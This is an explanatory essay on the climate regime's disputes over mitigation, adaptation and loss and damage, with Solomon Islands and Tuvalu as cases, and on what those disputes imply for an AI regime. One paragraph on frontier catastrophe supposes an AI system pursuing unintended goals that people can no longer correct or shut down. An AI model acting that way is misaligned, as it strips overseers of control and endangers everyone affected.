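# Mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage: what the climate regime's disputes imply for an international AI regime

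## Three kinds of climate claim and the question they raise for AI

Governments negotiate over climate change under three headings. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Adaptation means adjusting to current or expected climate change, for example with sea walls or drought-resistant crops. Loss and damage is the harm that mitigation and adaptation have not prevented. For more than thirty years developing states have argued that an international regime built around mitigation must also pay for adaptation and for loss and damage. Their dispute with richer states is a possible precedent for the newer question of whether international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) should deal only with the technology's gravest dangers or also with harm that reaches people sooner and in smaller amounts.

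Solomon Islands, a Pacific state of more than 900 islands and some 600,000 people, has claims under all three headings. It emits very little. *Solomon Islands Nationally Determined Contribution 3.0* (2025), the climate plan that the government filed with the United Nations, puts the country's share of global emissions below 0.0015%. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) profile *Solomon Islands* gives 0.09%, about sixty times as much, presumably because the two figures cover different sources of emissions.

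The sea around Solomon Islands has risen by 7 to 10 millimetres a year since 1994, among the fastest rates in the world. *Interactions between sea-level rise and wave exposure on reef island dynamics* (Albert, Leon and colleagues, 2016) compared aerial photographs and satellite images of 33 islands from 1947 to 2014. Five reef islands had vanished and six more were eroding severely. None of the five had a known history of permanent settlement, but the village of Nuatambu lost half its land, and ten of its houses fell into the sea between 2011 and 2014. Greenhouse gases are only part of the cause. Stronger trade winds since 1990 also raised the local sea level, and twelve islands in a more sheltered lagoon changed little, which suggests that waves caused much of the damage where the sea had risen.

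The history of Walande, a village in Malaita province, involves all three kinds of claim within one lifetime. Its people built a small artificial island in the 1940s and lived there until storms and very high tides wore it away. According to Human Rights Watch's *There's Just No More Land* (2025), villagers rebuilt their houses and stone walls several times. In 2009 a flood destroyed 16 houses, and most of the remaining families moved to the mainland, largely at their own expense. The walls were adaptation, and so was the move, though as a last resort. The island, now under water, is a loss. A 53-year-old former resident told Human Rights Watch that the villagers had expected to die where they were born. Overcrowding and a lack of fresh water also pushed people to leave, so here too the sea was not the only cause. How far inland the sea will reach depends partly on mitigation. The projections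 that Albert et al. cite range from 24 to 89 centimetres of rise between 1996 and 2090, depending on global emissions.

Emissions that nobody cuts create a need for adaptation, and adaptation that nobody pays for ends in loss. Walande's new site has a sea wall, built with outside funding in 2021. By 2023 the wire holding it together had rusted and begun to fall apart, and Human Rights Watch put the cost of reinforcing it at about US$25,000. If the money does not come and the sea takes the few hectares behind the wall, what was a claim for adaptation will have become one for loss and damage.

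States have never agreed on an official definition of loss and damage, and the differences between the definitions in use affect funding. *An interdisciplinary approach to the Loss and Damage fund* (Yaguma, Chin-Yee et al., 2026) describes several. A working definition from a 2012 UN literature review covers only impacts in developing countries, so it would include a flood in Honiara but not the same flood in Hamburg. Another scheme separates "un-avoided" losses, which someone could have prevented with more money or capacity, from "unavoidable" ones, such as a melted glacier, which no available measure could have prevented. Walande's land would be an un-avoided loss. Negotiators also distinguish economic losses, such as houses and crops, from non-economic ones, such as lives, health and cultural practices, which are hard to price.

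### Who pays and who gains

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so avoiding a tonne anywhere benefits every state. Economists call this a public good because no state can exclude another from the benefit, and one state's benefit does not reduce another's. Some states benefit more than others; a low-lying atoll, for example, has more to gain than a mountain country.

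The cost of mitigation falls on particular states. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a state $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, including $10 of damage to that state. The world gains $60 overall, but the state loses $30, so it has little reason to act alone. It has a reason to sign a treaty under which other states also cut, because their cuts protect it too. A rich emitter that pays for mitigation abroad is therefore paying partly for its own protection.

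Adaptation protects particular places, so they compete for adaptation money in a way that they cannot compete for a cooler climate. A sea wall, for example, protects the people behind it. In Tuvalu, a state of about 10,000 people on coral atolls, donors have paid roughly US$50 million for new land and coastal defences, or about US$5,000 per inhabitant. The Straits Times, in *Pacific leaders watch Tuvalu reclamation effort ahead of UN climate meet* (2026), reported that the works would soon have added 21 hectares to the main island, in a country of some 26 square kilometres. Human Rights Watch calculated that adaptation aid to Solomon Islands averaged US$20 per person per year from 2011 to 2021. The Tuvalu figure is a project total and the Solomon Islands figure a yearly average, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still very wide. The money spent on Tuvalu's shoreline does nothing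 to hold back the sea at Walande, in Solomon Islands.

Payments for loss and damage have narrower benefits still. The money goes to people who have already suffered losses, and it doesn't protect the payer. A donor may gain goodwill or a more stable neighbour, but it has little self-interested reason to pay, so claimants have mostly had to appeal to responsibility.

When a regime chooses which category to fund, it also chooses whom to benefit. Mitigation money tends to go where there are large emissions to cut. Solomon Islands emits almost nothing, so under a regime that paid only for mitigation, it would share in the global benefit but receive very little of the money. At the UN climate summit of November 2026, its prime minister, Matthew Cooper Wale, asked for immediate and deep cuts by the major emitters and for grants paid through national systems. He said climate-related disasters cost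 the country an estimated $79 million a year, or 5% of its economic output, as Anews reported in *Pacific island nations warn of rising seas, demand more climate financing* (2026). He also said that several inhabited islands had already disappeared. That claim goes further than the survey of 1947 to 2014, in which the five vanished islands had no settled population, although Walande's artificial island would fit his description.

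The choice also divides people by generation. *Assessment of Sea Level Rise and Associated Impacts for Tuvalu* (2023), by NASA's sea-level team, compares projections under low and high emissions. The central estimates differ by 6 centimetres in 2050, but by 2100 they range from 0.45 to 0.83 metres, excluding the least certain ice-sheet processes. Cutting emissions now will therefore barely change the sea level that Tuvalu's present adults face in middle age, but it will matter a great deal to their grandchildren. Even on the lowest emissions path, NASA expects more than 100 days of flooding a year by the end of the century if Tuvalu builds no further protection.

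Flooding is a better measure of the danger to Tuvalu than land loss, because the country has not shrunk so far. Kench, Ford and Owen (2018), in *Patterns of island change and persistence offer alternate adaptation pathways*, measured all 101 of its islands and found that their total land area had grown by 2.9% over four decades. They concluded that the islands would remain habitable for the next century, which strengthens the case for adaptation and weakens the claim that Tuvalu will inevitably disappear.

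### The Convention and how it divides responsibility

States negotiate these claims under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Under Article 2, the "ultimate objective" of the Convention and any related legal instrument is mitigation, specifically "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The article uses the word "adapt" only once, to say that ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, and it does not mention compensation. Other articles do deal with adaptation, but the text still gave states that wanted money for a sea wall or a village lost to the sea a weaker starting position than states that wanted emissions cut. States did not agree to create a dedicated fund for loss and damage until 2022.

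The parties meet every year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. The 27th meeting, COP27, agreed to that fund, and Wale spoke at COP31. The parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, so the COP decides by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no party formally objects. In practice the presiding country has some room to judge what counts as an objection. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican presidency declared a package of decisions adopted even though Bolivia objected aloud.

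Consensus gives a small state more weight than it would have in most other forums, because it can threaten to hold up a text that large states want. Large emitters, oil exporters, and any state that would have to pay can do the same. A demand for money therefore succeeds only on terms that the prospective payers will not block.

Small states make up for their size by negotiating in groups. The largest group, the G77 and China, has more than 130 developing states as members, including both oil exporters and atolls threatened by rising seas. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) represents about forty small-island and low-lying states, and the least developed countries have their own group. Membership overlaps, and the *Solomon Islands* entry in the database Climate Change Laws of the World lists the country in all three groups. In most arguments about money, these groups face the European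 Union and the Umbrella Group, a loose coalition that has included the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia.

The groups often argue over the principle in Article 3.1 that the parties should protect the climate system in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states share the duty to act, but not to the same extent, and under the article developed countries should therefore take the lead.

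The principle leaves open whether developed countries owe more because they did more of the damage or because they can better afford to pay. In *Untangling the Gordian knot*, a study of how international law has treated the principle, Rajamani (2026) points to a difference between two 1992 texts. The non-binding Rio Declaration links developed countries' responsibility to the pressure their societies put on the environment, while Article 3 of the binding Convention omits that link and refers to capabilities. Developed countries account for 57% of the carbon dioxide released by fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries for 0.4%. Developed states acknowledged in the Convention's preamble that most emissions had come from them, but they would not accept in the operative text that they owed something as a result.

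In a July 2025 advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change, the International Court of Justice took a side, reading the principle as resting on historical and current emissions as well as on capabilities. It also held that a state's status as developed or developing can change over time, a finding unwelcome to some of the larger emerging economies. But the court added that the principle creates no new obligations by itself and only guides the interpretation of other rules. Rajamani doubts that the climate treaties can apply the stronger version, because under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each state largely decides its own contribution.

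She also notes that the court did not expressly treat vulnerability as a ground for differentiation, a gap that bears directly on Solomon Islands. The principle as it stands distinguishes states by how much they should do. It is much less clear about how much a state should receive because it is badly exposed, and both adaptation and loss and damage depend on that.

### A proposed correspondence for AI

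Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Building frontier systems takes enormous computing power and a great deal of money, and a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, do nearly all of it.

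Frontier catastrophe is very large and possibly irreversible harm from these systems. It could come through misuse, for instance if someone used a system to help make a biological weapon or to disable a power grid. It could also come through loss of human control, if a system pursued goals its developers did not intend and people could no longer correct it or shut it down. Experts disagree widely about how likely either is. The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 began from this concern. An international regime centred on frontier catastrophe would resemble the Convention as Article 2 frames it, with one overriding danger and one objective.

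Most states have no frontier AI developer, just as most have no large share of past emissions. People in these states may first encounter AI through voice-cloning fraud, a faulty benefits system or an attack on a hospital's computers. If the climate categories apply to AI, these states could make three kinds of claim. The first corresponds to mitigation in the climate regime, but "prevention" is a clearer name for it because AI writers use "mitigation" for any reduction of risk.

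| Climate category | Proposed AI counterpart | What it would involve | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Prevention | Limits, tests and safeguards on frontier AI, so that a catastrophe does not happen | Everyone, including states with no AI industry |
| Adaptation | Resilience | Helping a society withstand harmful uses or failures of systems that already exist | Mainly the places that receive the help |
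| Loss and damage | Redress | Compensation or repair after harm has occurred | The people who suffered the harm |

Each row of the table is a hypothesis that depends on an assumption that could be false. Prevention resembles mitigation only if a catastrophe would harm other countries, so that a state without frontier developers gains from restraint in a state that has them. Resilience resembles adaptation only if its benefits stay mostly local, which is true of training hospital staff to work through a computer failure but not of repairing a flaw in software used worldwide. Redress requires victims to show which system harmed them and who should be held responsible, possibly in another country and against a company that has never operated in their own.

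The climate disputes raise the questions of whether states outside the AI frontier are likely to demand resilience and redress in return for supporting prevention, what they might have to give up to get them, and whether this wider bargain would make a catastrophe less likely or only slow the talks. Another question is where the comparison fails, since greenhouse gases build up over a century from millions of sources, while a handful of companies can change the frontier of AI within months.

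## How adaptation became a goal alongside emissions cuts

When governments wrote the Convention in the early 1990s, many of the people most worried about climate change did not want to discuss adaptation because they feared that planning for a warmer world would make the warming easier to accept. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in *Earth in the Balance* (1992) that believing we can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness". In a 1997 essay, the geographer Robert Kates called this camp the preventionists and contrasted them with adaptationists, who expected people and markets to adjust without special policies. Neither camp had much reason to push for adaptation funding.

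The preventionists had some reason to fear that adaptation would weaken efforts to cut emissions. A rich country that can wall off its own coast has less reason to cut its emissions, which keep raising sea levels for countries that cannot afford walls. Researchers have since run experiments on whether talk of adaptation weakens support for mitigation. A similar objection could arise for AI if money for coping with faulty or misused systems made it easier to keep building dangerous ones.

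Roger Pielke Jr, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and colleagues (2007) attacked the reluctance in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature*. They argued that people need protection however fast emissions fall, because cuts take decades to affect the climate. They also argued that much of the danger has little to do with greenhouse gases. Around Manila Bay in the Philippines, the sea was rising by a few millimetres a year while the land sank by centimetres because people were pumping out groundwater. The Convention defines climate change as change caused by human activity. They objected that this definition limited adaptation to the extra harm from emissions, when poor communities needed protection from all floods and storms.

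Their argument is a strong case for spending on adaptation, but it is awkward for a state that wants foreign emitters to pay. If groundwater pumping explains most of the flooding in a district, a distant emitter can argue that it owes very little for the sea wall. Developing states have wanted both a broad definition of adaptation, which fits what people need, and a narrow one, which fits the claim that polluters should pay.

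Later research also gives reasons for caution about adaptation spending. *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 empirical studies and found that some projects reinforced existing vulnerability or moved it to other people, partly because funders relabelled existing development schemes as adaptation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2022 that adaptation becomes less effective as warming increases, and that some ecosystems have already reached the point where it can no longer protect them. The preventionists were therefore right that adaptation cannot replace emissions cuts, but this did not justify leaving it unfunded.

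### From the Convention to Paris

Developing states had secured a claim to adaptation money in the original Convention. Article 4.4 says developed countries "shall" help particularly vulnerable developing countries meet the costs of adaptation. The word "shall" makes this binding, but the article sets no amount, deadline or formula for dividing the cost among developed countries.

Article 4.8 requires all parties to consider what developing countries need, including funding, insurance and technology, to deal with both climate change and the economic effects of other countries' climate policies. Its list of countries therefore runs from small islands to states that depend on fossil fuel exports. Oil exporters could claim for lost sales under the same paragraph that atolls used to claim for floods, and for years they insisted that the two claims advance together. Belonging to the same large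 negotiating group as the oil exporters gave the islands more allies, but it also tied their claim to one that developed countries were never likely to accept.

Adaptation received little money in the 1990s. The Convention's main funding channel, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), existed to pay for projects with global environmental benefits, such as solar plants, rather than projects with local benefits, such as sea walls. In 1995 the parties divided adaptation into stages, beginning with studies and planning, and funding hardly went beyond those first steps for the rest of the decade.

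At Marrakesh in 2001 the parties created three funds. The United States had just rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for developed countries, and the remaining developed states needed wide support to save it. Two of the funds relied on voluntary contributions. The Least Developed Countries Fund paid the poorest states to list their most urgent needs and then to act on them, while the Special Climate Change Fund was open to all developing countries.

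The third, the Adaptation Fund, had its own income. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a project that cut emissions in a developing country, such as a wind farm in India, could earn one carbon credit for each tonne avoided and sell the credits to developed countries that needed help meeting their limits. The Adaptation Fund received 2% of most projects' credits and sold them, so no donor parliament had to vote for the money each year. Developing countries also held a majority on the Fund's board, and their national institutions could apply for money directly instead of going through a development bank or a UN agency.

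The levy made the Fund's income depend on the carbon price. Credits sold for more than €20 in 2008 but for less than €1 by the end of 2012, as European demand collapsed. The levy has raised only about $200 million in total, and the Fund came to depend on donations after all. The levy also had a fairness problem because it fell on projects in developing countries, which therefore paid for part of their own protection.

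Adaptation gained standing in the negotiations faster than it gained funding. The Bali Action Plan of 2007 made it one of four main subjects for a new agreement, alongside mitigation, technology and finance, which gave it regular negotiating time. At Cancún in 2010, the parties agreed that adaptation "must be addressed with the same priority as mitigation". They set up an Adaptation Committee to advise them and a process for writing national adaptation plans. They also created the Green Climate Fund, whose board decided in 2014 to aim to divide its money evenly between mitigation and adaptation.

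The Paris Agreement of 2015 put this parity into a treaty. Article 7 sets a global goal of "enhancing adaptive capacity, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability" and commits each party, "as appropriate", to plan for adaptation. Under Article 9.4, finance "should aim to achieve a balance" between adaptation and mitigation, taking into account the need for public and grant-based money for adaptation. "Should" is weaker than "shall", and the parties never defined "balance".

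Adaptation is also harder to check than mitigation, which has a temperature limit and a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can add a sea wall in Solomon Islands to a drought warning in Kenya, because adaptation has no such unit. A resilience goal for AI would have the same difficulty, since there is no common unit for a hospital's ability to work through a computer failure and a bank's ability to detect a cloned voice.

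### Parity on paper and the money behind it

In 2022, seven years after the Paris Agreement, mitigation still received about twice as much climate finance for developing countries as adaptation did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024), counted $115.9 billion in total that year. About 60% went to mitigation and 28% to adaptation, and the rest served both.

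The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares adaptation money with need every year. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, about $1 billion more than in 2023, and that developing countries will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035. That is about ten times the 2024 amount. Developing countries' own governments already spend more on adaptation than they receive, about $50 billion a year, according to the UNEP estimate in Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026).

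The estimate of need is much less certain than the estimate of funding. UNEP combines computer models with the costs that governments put in their own plans, and governments seeking funds have no reason to understate them. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025) got $310 billion a year from one method and $365 billion from the other. The newer figure of $305 billion leaves out most of the private sector's needs, which Down To Earth put at another $260 billion. Still, even if the true need were half of $305 billion, current funding would cover only about a fifth of it.

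Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reported that loans made up 55% of adaptation finance in 2024 and grants 44%. About half of the lending, or more than a quarter of the total, was on commercial terms, so developing countries must repay it at close to market rates. Terms were better for the least developed countries, where 88% of the funding was concessional (grants or cheap loans), and for small island states, where 78% was.

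Some adaptation finance also does little for adaptation. UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities and found that only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale. Resilience was a secondary benefit of another 75, and 21 had no direct adaptation purpose. This resembles the relabelling Eriksen and colleagues described, and it suggests that the headline figures overstate the protection people get.

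Private investors have not filled the gap because the two kinds of project earn money differently. Suppose a solar farm costs $10 million and sells $1.2 million of electricity a year. Its owner can repay a loan from those sales. A sea wall that costs the same and prevents $1.5 million of flood damage a year is worth more to society, but the avoided losses are spread over thousands of households, and the builder cannot charge them for the protection. The wall's owner can repay a loan only out of taxes or aid. The sea wall at Walande, for example, earns no revenue that could repay a loan.

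Some adaptation does earn an income. Farmers buy drought-resistant seed, and water companies charge for a more reliable supply. Carbon News reported that UNEP estimated in 2025 that private investors put about $5 billion a year into public adaptation priorities. They could realistically invest $50 billion a year, by UNEP's estimate, if governments changed their policies and used cheap public money to take on part of the risk. Even $50 billion would cover only about a sixth of the estimated need, leaving most of the work to governments.

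### Doubling, tripling and the missing baseline

Adaptation's equal status with mitigation had not led to balanced finance, so developing states began to ask for numerical targets. At Glasgow in 2021, the COP urged developed countries to at least double their adaptation finance, from about $20 billion in 2019 to about $40 billion by 2025.

In 2025, UNEP expected developed countries to miss the target. A year later it said they could still meet it, because development banks had probably increased their funding considerably during 2025. Meeting the target would have required total finance to grow by between 26% and 42% in 2025, after growing by only $1 billion in 2024. The final figures for 2025 are not yet available.

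At Belém in 2025 the parties called for "efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035". The least developed countries had wanted tripling by 2030. The call specifies no starting year or amount and does not commit any particular country to pay, though the same decision separately urges developed countries to increase what they provide. The starting amount matters a great deal, because each of the following readings would count as a tripling.

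| Starting point | Amount a year | Tripled | Share of need in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance in 2019 | about $20 billion | $60 billion | 14% |
| Finance in 2023, as UNEP reported it in 2025 | $26 billion | $78 billion | 19% |
| Finance in 2024, low estimate | $28.2 billion | $85 billion | 20% |
| Glasgow target for 2025 | $40 billion | $120 billion | 29% |

The last column uses a need of $420 billion, which is UNEP's $305 billion adjusted for inflation. The last two rows correspond to UNEP's own range for a successful tripling, $85 billion to $120 billion. On the first row's reading of the target, donors were already almost halfway there in 2024 and need to increase their funding by about 7% a year. On the last row's reading, they were less than a quarter of the way there and need an increase of about 14% a year. The two targets differ by $60 billion a year, roughly twice what donors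 now provide.

Inflation reduces what the amount in every row can buy. If donors' money loses value at the rate UNEP assumes for needs, $85 billion in 2035 will buy what about $62 billion buys at the prices behind the $305 billion estimate. Funding would have tripled since 2024 but would buy only a little more than twice as much protection.

The total also depends on which money is counted and how. The African Group, which negotiates for the continent's states, wanted the parties at COP31 to settle whether private money counts and how to credit donors for lending by development banks. It also asked whether a loan should count at its full value or at its "grant equivalent", the part that amounts to a gift. A $100 million loan at market rates counts as $100 million by the first method and close to zero by the second. Because more than half of adaptation finance is loans, a donor that meets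 a target by the first method could fall far short by the second.

The G77 and China asked for "tripling the doubling", or $120 billion. Developed countries proposed an option with no text on adaptation finance, according to *Parties clash over adaptation finance* (Hong, 2026), an account by the Third World Network, which generally supports developing countries' positions. AOSIS said even $120 billion would fall short of what developing countries need.

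A draft of 16 November would have set the larger target of at least $120 billion a year by 2035, with milestones and monitoring, WAM's *COP31* (2026) reported. A later draft left the number out, which alarmed campaigners quoted in Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*. It postponed the question of the baseline until November 2027, under a planned roadmap described in Business Today's *COP31 promises to triple adaptation finance by 2035*. The parties then failed to adopt the overall political text that contained the roadmap. Negotiators also removed the proposed baseline and delivery pathway from the separate decision on the global adaptation goal, Down To Earth (2026) reported.

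The promise to triple adaptation finance still stands, but the amount is undefined. Ghana's minister Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, speaking for the African Group, said that "a commitment without a baseline cannot be called finance" (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*). The vagueness probably helped the parties reach agreement in Belém, since a donor could take "triple" to mean $60 billion and an African negotiator could take it to mean $120 billion. States that want money for AI resilience could win a similar pledge quite easily, but it would be just as hard to enforce unless the text also specified who pays, the starting amount and the rules for counting.

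### The indicators and the Adaptation Fund at COP31

COP31 made more progress on measuring adaptation than on paying for it. In 2023 the parties turned the general goal in Article 7 into a framework of 11 targets, and at Belém they adopted 59 indicators to track them. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the parties agreed at COP31 to have a technical task force improve the indicators, using voluntary tests by countries. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* also mentions a timetable for the tests and a new platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans. The parties will review the indicators in 2029. Because testing is voluntary, the first results will come from countries with the staff and data to run the tests, and these are unlikely to be the countries that most need help.

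The parties also settled a two-year dispute over how to move the Adaptation Fund, whose rules still tied it to the Kyoto Protocol even though the Protocol's carbon market had dwindled. The Fund will now serve only the Paris Agreement, and developing countries will keep their majority on its 17-member board. According to Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund*, the move will allow the Fund to collect a mandatory 5% of the credits from the Paris Agreement's new carbon market, along with voluntary contributions from carbon trades between states.

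Donors pledged about $50 million to the Fund at COP31, or 4% of its target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. The Fund collects pledges at these meetings every year. Meeting the target would bring in about $300 million a year, or 0.1% of the need that UNEP estimates.

The new levy is unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. At $10 a credit, the Fund would have to sell 30 million credits a year to raise $300 million. Because the levy takes 5% of the credits issued, the market would have to issue 600 million a year. The Kyoto market issued a little over two billion in total.

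## From an insurance proposal in 1991 to a fund in 2022

In 1991, while governments were still drafting the climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an International Insurance Pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) to compensate vulnerable countries for losses from sea-level rise. *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (AOSIS, 1991) set out who would pay, how to divide the bill and what a claimant had to show. Developing states did not obtain a fund until 2022, and by then they had given up most of that design.

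### What Vanuatu proposed

Under the proposal, the industrialised developed countries would pay compulsory contributions into a pool, and the most vulnerable small-island and low-lying coastal developing countries could claim from it. Other developing states would neither pay nor receive, though the island states suggested a parallel scheme for countries prone to drought and desertification. Payers and claimants would jointly control the body that ran the pool. A separate International Climate Fund would pay for sea walls and similar protection, so adaptation and compensation had separate budgets from the start.

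Linnerooth-Bayer and colleagues classify the "insurance" pool as a compensation fund, because people normally buy insurance to cover themselves and the states paying into this pool could never claim from it.

The island states took the formula for contributions from the Brussels Supplementary Convention, a treaty on compensating victims of nuclear reactor accidents, which is reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention of 29th July 1960*. As amended in 1982, the treaty provides money in three layers. The reactor operator's insurance pays at least the first 5 million Special Drawing Rights, a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund defines. The state where the reactor stands pays the next layer, up to 175 million. All the member states share the cost between 175 and 300 million, divided half by national income and half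 by the thermal power of their reactors. The island states copied this division but replaced reactor power with carbon dioxide emissions.

The nuclear treaty was a weaker precedent for the rest of the scheme. Its members were mostly European states that agreed to help one another because any of them might suffer the next accident. The operator and the host state also had to pay before the other members did. The island states were asking rich countries to cover other countries' losses, and there was no single polluter to pay first.

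In symbols, a country's share of the bill was:

share = ½ × (its national income ÷ the payers' total income) + ½ × (its emissions ÷ the payers' total emissions)

Suppose the paying countries together earn $16 trillion a year and emit 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The proposal did not set the size of the levy, so assume it is 0.1% of their combined income, or $16 billion. An invented country, Norland, earns $800 billion, which is 5% of the group's income, and emits 1.2 billion tonnes, which is 10% of its emissions. Norland's share of the levy is the average of the two, 7.5%, so it pays $1.2 billion, or 0.15% of its national income.

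The island states argued that the formula would encourage rich countries to cut emissions, but at this levy the incentive would be slight. If Norland halved its emissions while the others changed nothing, its bill would fall by roughly $380 million, to about $820 million. That is a saving of 63 cents for each of the 600 million tonnes cut, and very few cuts of that size cost so little per tonne.

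The formula also counted only emissions from the year before the levy, so a country that had burned coal for a century and then stopped would pay no more than an equally rich country that had never burned any. *The new climate fund for loss and damage of the Paris Agreement*, a study of the negotiations up to 2024, presents the proposal as an attempt to put historical responsibility into practice. Historical responsibility was part of the argument for the proposal, but the formula left out all earlier emissions.

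The island states tried hard to make the scheme acceptable to the states that would pay. Nobody would contribute for ten years, by which time scientists hoped to know more about how fast the sea would rise. Even then, contributions would be due only if the global sea level was rising at an agreed rate or had reached an agreed height. A country would have to wait a year after the sea had passed both global and local thresholds before it could claim. Payouts would be limited to the money in the pool, which claimants would share if their claims exceeded it. By the proposal's estimate, $1 billion invested at 5% above inflation would grow to $4.3 billion in 30 years.

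The pool's coverage depended on how people responded to the sea. The pool would pay for what people lost when they abandoned land, while the Climate Fund would pay for walls to protect it. The island states also wanted the pool to cover most of the cost of "accommodation", an intermediate response such as raising houses on stilts or planting crops that tolerate salt, when the danger was immediate. At Walande, the village in Solomon Islands that lost its artificial island, the Climate Fund would have covered the stone walls, and the pool would have covered the homes and the island itself.

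Valuing assets was harder. The proposal would have priced marketed assets using the area's economic output and everything else using formulas that states had yet to agree on. The island states pointed out that a submerged island with almost no economy could still be somebody's homeland. Its state might also lose rights over the surrounding 200 nautical miles of sea. The island states wanted the valuation to count the benefit of keeping a place for future use and the worth of its existence. Slides from a UNFCCC (2007) meeting still endorsed the idea that polluters should pay but called the original design problematic, citing asset valuation as an example.

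Two other rules dealt with questions that were later disputed. The pool would at first exclude hurricanes, because scientists could not yet prove that climate change had caused them. Its managers would also ask whether a country could reasonably have prevented a loss, but they would have to take its finances into account, so a poor state could not lose its claim merely because it hadn't built a wall it couldn't afford.

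In December 1991 negotiators put the whole scheme into the draft convention as an annex. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991) shows it in square brackets, which usually mark text that states have not agreed on. The annex stayed in the draft until the last negotiating session in May 1992. According to Wilford, in *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, negotiators then removed every substantive annex. They had too little time to settle the details before the Rio summit, and some countries did not want detailed mechanisms in the Convention at all.

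Müller, in *Nomen est Omen!*, gives more weight to the proposal's references to compensation and liability. CSSN's *Loss and Damage Finance* (2022), a briefing by social scientists openly critical of rich states, reports that the United States in particular opposed any text that moved towards either. The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of time explains why the annex was removed in 1992, along with other annexes, but not why the scheme did not return later, although Wilford expected it to. The Convention kept only a mention of insurance in Article 4.8, alongside its promise of help with adaptation costs.

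### From a phrase to a mechanism

Over the next fifteen years the island states gained little except an agreement, made at Marrakesh in 2001, to hold workshops on insurance. In 2007 the Bali Action Plan became the first COP decision to mention "loss and damage", listing ways of addressing it among the subjects to consider under adaptation. The plan promised no money, but claimants could now say that the parties had agreed to discuss the matter.

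A year after Bali, AOSIS (2008) cited the Bali wording to support a larger version of its 1991 scheme, with separate parts for insurance, risk management and compensation. The compensation part now covered losses beyond those from sea-level rise, such as damaged reefs, declining fisheries and salty groundwater. Contributions would again depend on national income and emissions.

The parties did not adopt the plan. At Cancún in 2010 they instead created a work programme of workshops and expert meetings on loss and damage. *The new climate fund for loss and damage of the Paris Agreement* calls this a procedural decision, the kind that parties take when one group wants a new institution and another will not accept it. A work programme can postpone a decision for years, but the parties asked for recommendations from this one by 2012.

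By the Doha talks that year, the least developed countries, which had previously concentrated on adaptation, had joined the island states. CSSN reports that the new alliance surprised the rich countries. Eight states, including China, Bolivia and the Philippines, had asked for a "solidarity fund to provide compensation". The United States tried to delete the paragraph that would create a mechanism. It also opposed any money beyond the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised for mitigation and adaptation. Developing states refused to accept any outcome without a mechanism, and the talks ran over time.

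The Doha conference adopted the first COP decision devoted to loss and damage, with a commitment to set up institutional arrangements the following year. In return, the United States secured agreement that the arrangements would come under the Cancún Adaptation Framework. Claimants, who had argued for years that loss and damage begins where adaptation ends, now had to pursue it as a branch of adaptation.

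Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines as the Warsaw conference of 2013 opened. Yeb Saño, the head of the Philippine delegation, announced a hunger strike in the plenary hall and won wide support from the press and campaigners. One of CSSN's informants called this a public-relations nightmare for the rich states that opposed a loss and damage mechanism. Later, the G77 and China walked out of a negotiating session, angry at an Australian delegation whose members had come in T-shirts.

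The conference created the Warsaw International Mechanism for Loss and Damage to improve knowledge, coordinate the organisations working on the subject, and strengthen action and support. The mechanism has an executive committee but no fund. The draft from the G77 and China had referred to financial support, and the United States and Canada objected. Calliari, Serdeczny and Vanhala (2020), in *Making sense of the politics in the climate change loss & damage debate*, found that work on support had fallen behind the mechanism's other work. The committee first considered support in depth in 2020, seven years after Warsaw. Until then, a government planning to move a village could get studies and expert advice through the mechanism, but no money to build the houses.

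### The Paris bargain

In the negotiations for the Paris Agreement, developing states wanted loss and damage to have its own article. An early draft included an option that mentioned liability and compensation. Before the conference, the G77 and China made a large concession by settling on a separate article without those words. The United States and its partners in the Umbrella Group proposed leaving the subject out.

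Shortly before the conference, John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said the United States did not mind discussing loss and damage but could not accept wording that created a legal remedy. Congress "will never buy into" such an agreement, he said, and the attempt would "kill the deal". The United States had emitted more carbon dioxide since the industrial revolution than any other country, so a treaty basis for liability could have exposed it to claims with no obvious limit. President Obama also intended to join without a Senate vote, which would have been difficult if the agreement had imposed large new legal obligations.

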